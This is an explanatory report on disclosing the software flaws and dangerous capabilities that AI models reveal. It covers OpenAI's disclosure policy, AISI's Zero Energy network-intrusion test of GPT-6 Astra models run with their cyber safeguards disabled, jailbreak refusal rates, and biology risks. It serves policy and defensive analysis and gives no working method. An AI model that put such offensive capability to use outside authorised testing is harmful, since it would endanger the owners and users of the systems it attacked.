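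Faster releases would shorten this gap but leave less time for testing. The Badlock and Zerologon updates both caused problems for some users. Administrators who install hundreds of fixes in a hurry should expect more such failures, some of which could disable important systems. They can reduce the damage by updating a few machines first and keeping a way to restore the old version.

### What OpenAI does with the flaws its models find

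Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before OpenAI reports it privately. OpenAI doesn't commit to a publication date. It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor isn't dealing with it. It can also bring in CISA or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

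Without a fixed deadline, an overloaded volunteer has more time to write a careful fix. But a slow vendor can't be sure how long OpenAI will wait, and users can't tell how long the process may take. Anthropic's fixed deadlines put more pressure on vendors but are harder to meet when hundreds of reports arrive together.

Testing a model's abilities can turn up software flaws that need reporting. Fortune reported that GPT-6 Astra, in a test built around 20 known vulnerabilities, also found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the maintainers. The ordinary software disclosure procedure could handle those two flaws, but not the model's ability to find them.

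### What do public capability reports tell defenders and attackers?

Government testers sometimes publish what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test.

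Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to an invented research company. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had a weak route that AISI had planted for the model to find. This one had none, so the models had to discover their own way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

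| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. An error in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. Automated security controls were running, but nobody was watching the network and responding. The test therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection by a competent security team.

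The models may still be able to do more than the result shows. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and its experience with Mythos Preview supports this. In April, AISI reported that the model could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, AISI had reported that the model could complete both simulations.

The December report gives defenders useful independent confirmation of OpenAI's own assessment, which had put both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. It also shows that the model needed a median of $168 and no human help, so organisations that assumed only a well-funded team could get through their defences have reason to reconsider. But a capability report contains no patch and identifies no faulty product, so defenders may not know what to do about it.

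The NCSC tried to fill that gap the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is standard security advice on a much shorter timetable, and it fits the attacks the NCSC has seen. The agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used known weaknesses and often cheap open models, so organisations could have stopped many of them by installing existing fixes.

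Attackers learn less from a capability report than from a software advisory. They learn which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking and roughly what an attack might cost, but not a working method. OpenAI had also published its own risk rating two weeks before AISI's report. Attackers still have to get past the public version's safeguards, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

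A report is more useful if it also covers what the model can't do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges and none at the highest level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent of the hard ones. Defenders can plan better with results like these than with a single success on one network.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before its release but published the results two weeks afterwards. OpenAI had the findings in time to tighten its safeguards, but most defenders had no head start. Governments could privately warn the operators of critical systems as soon as they have a result like this, even if the public report takes longer to write.

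### Why biology is harder

Suppose a tester finds that a model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. There is no software maintainer to notify. In the United States, under the 2024 proposal, the report would go to bodies such as the Department of Health and Human Services and to the companies that make DNA to order.

Those companies can screen orders by comparing them with the DNA of known pathogens. If a model can design a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble a known pathogen, this check may miss it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest developing methods that don't depend only on similarity. Scientists would have to invent and test these methods, and then every company would have to use them, because a customer turned away by one could try another.

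Medical defences take even longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally quick, but regulators authorised them nearly a year after the virus's genome was published, and most people waited months more for a dose. By comparison, a maintainer can fix a typical serious flaw found by Mythos Preview in about two weeks.

A hacking model also helps defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A model that can help make a virus doesn't also provide a treatment, although better biological design tools may speed up vaccine research. Limits on access therefore have to hold for much longer in biology, and releasing the weights of such a model would be a far more serious mistake than releasing those of a hacking model.

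Public reports on biology need more caution for the same reason. AISI could describe its cyber test in some detail without helping anyone much. A biology report should probably state that a model has crossed a danger threshold and leave out which steps it helped with. Early warnings are easier to give in biology, because the first to warn are a limited number of agencies and DNA suppliers, far fewer than the 680 open-source projects to which Anthropic has sent reports.

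### How much of the 2024 proposal exists?

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a process that divides the work among several organisations. In their cyber example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells a government coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA runs its own tests to check the finding, and the government and the developer then use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything similar.

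Their seven recommendations have fared unevenly:

| Recommendation | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A government coordinator for capability reports | None in full; Gold Eagle handles software flaws |
| Lead agencies for each type of risk | The NSA judges models' hacking ability; biology has no obvious equivalent |
| Government capacity to test models | CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain |
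| A common language for reports | Draft severity scales, but for jailbreaks |
| Ways for outside researchers to report capabilities | Channels mainly for software flaws and jailbreaks |
| Response plans and contacts with defenders | Glasswing and OpenAI's programme for approved users |
| Help for defenders in using the capability | The same two programmes |

Testing and direct help for defenders have advanced the most, probably because developers and governments could start on them without a new law. The coordinator is the most important missing part. The proposal built on reporting requirements in the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Current American arrangements for testing models before release are voluntary.

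With Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself discovered the capability, decided how dangerous it was, chose which defenders to help and controlled their access. It also talked to US officials, but a less willing developer could have skipped that step. Anthropic acknowledged in April that an independent body with public and private members might be better suited to such work in the long term.

### Who gets the head start?

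Tech Jack Solutions, a technology firm, pointed out that organisations outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview, no matter how good their security was or how much they could pay. Many of the first partners were among the world's richest companies. They could secure their products before smaller competitors, and some also sell the security services that everyone else would need.

It made sense to start with the makers of widely used software, because a flaw in Windows or an Apple phone endangers far more people than one in a small firm's product, and the repair protects customers who never had access to the model. Every extra organisation also adds people who might leak findings or misuse the model. These reasons justify giving priority to widely used software, but not excluding a small team that maintains a component inside thousands of other products. Anthropic included some open-source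 organisations from the start and let individual maintainers apply for access.

The October programme weakens the criticism considerably. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individual researchers and maintainers can now apply for the basic tier by proving their identity and describing their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The higher tiers are open only to organisations. Small testing firms can qualify for the middle tier if they have at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, among other evidence. But by October the launch partners had already had the model for at least six months.

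The complaint about favouring American allies is harder to dismiss. Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. But Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, which covers tests of power grids and payment systems. Countries outside the alliance have these systems too. Foreign partners also learned in June that the US government could cut off their access, and American organisations came first when it began to restore Mythos 5.

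A government has an understandable reason not to give a powerful hacking tool to a hostile state, but it could still share the tool's results. If Mythos finds a flaw in software that a hospital in Brazil or Indonesia uses, the hospital needs only the fix and enough warning to install it. National response centres could receive those warnings without access to the model, much as CERT/CC already notifies vendors around the world.
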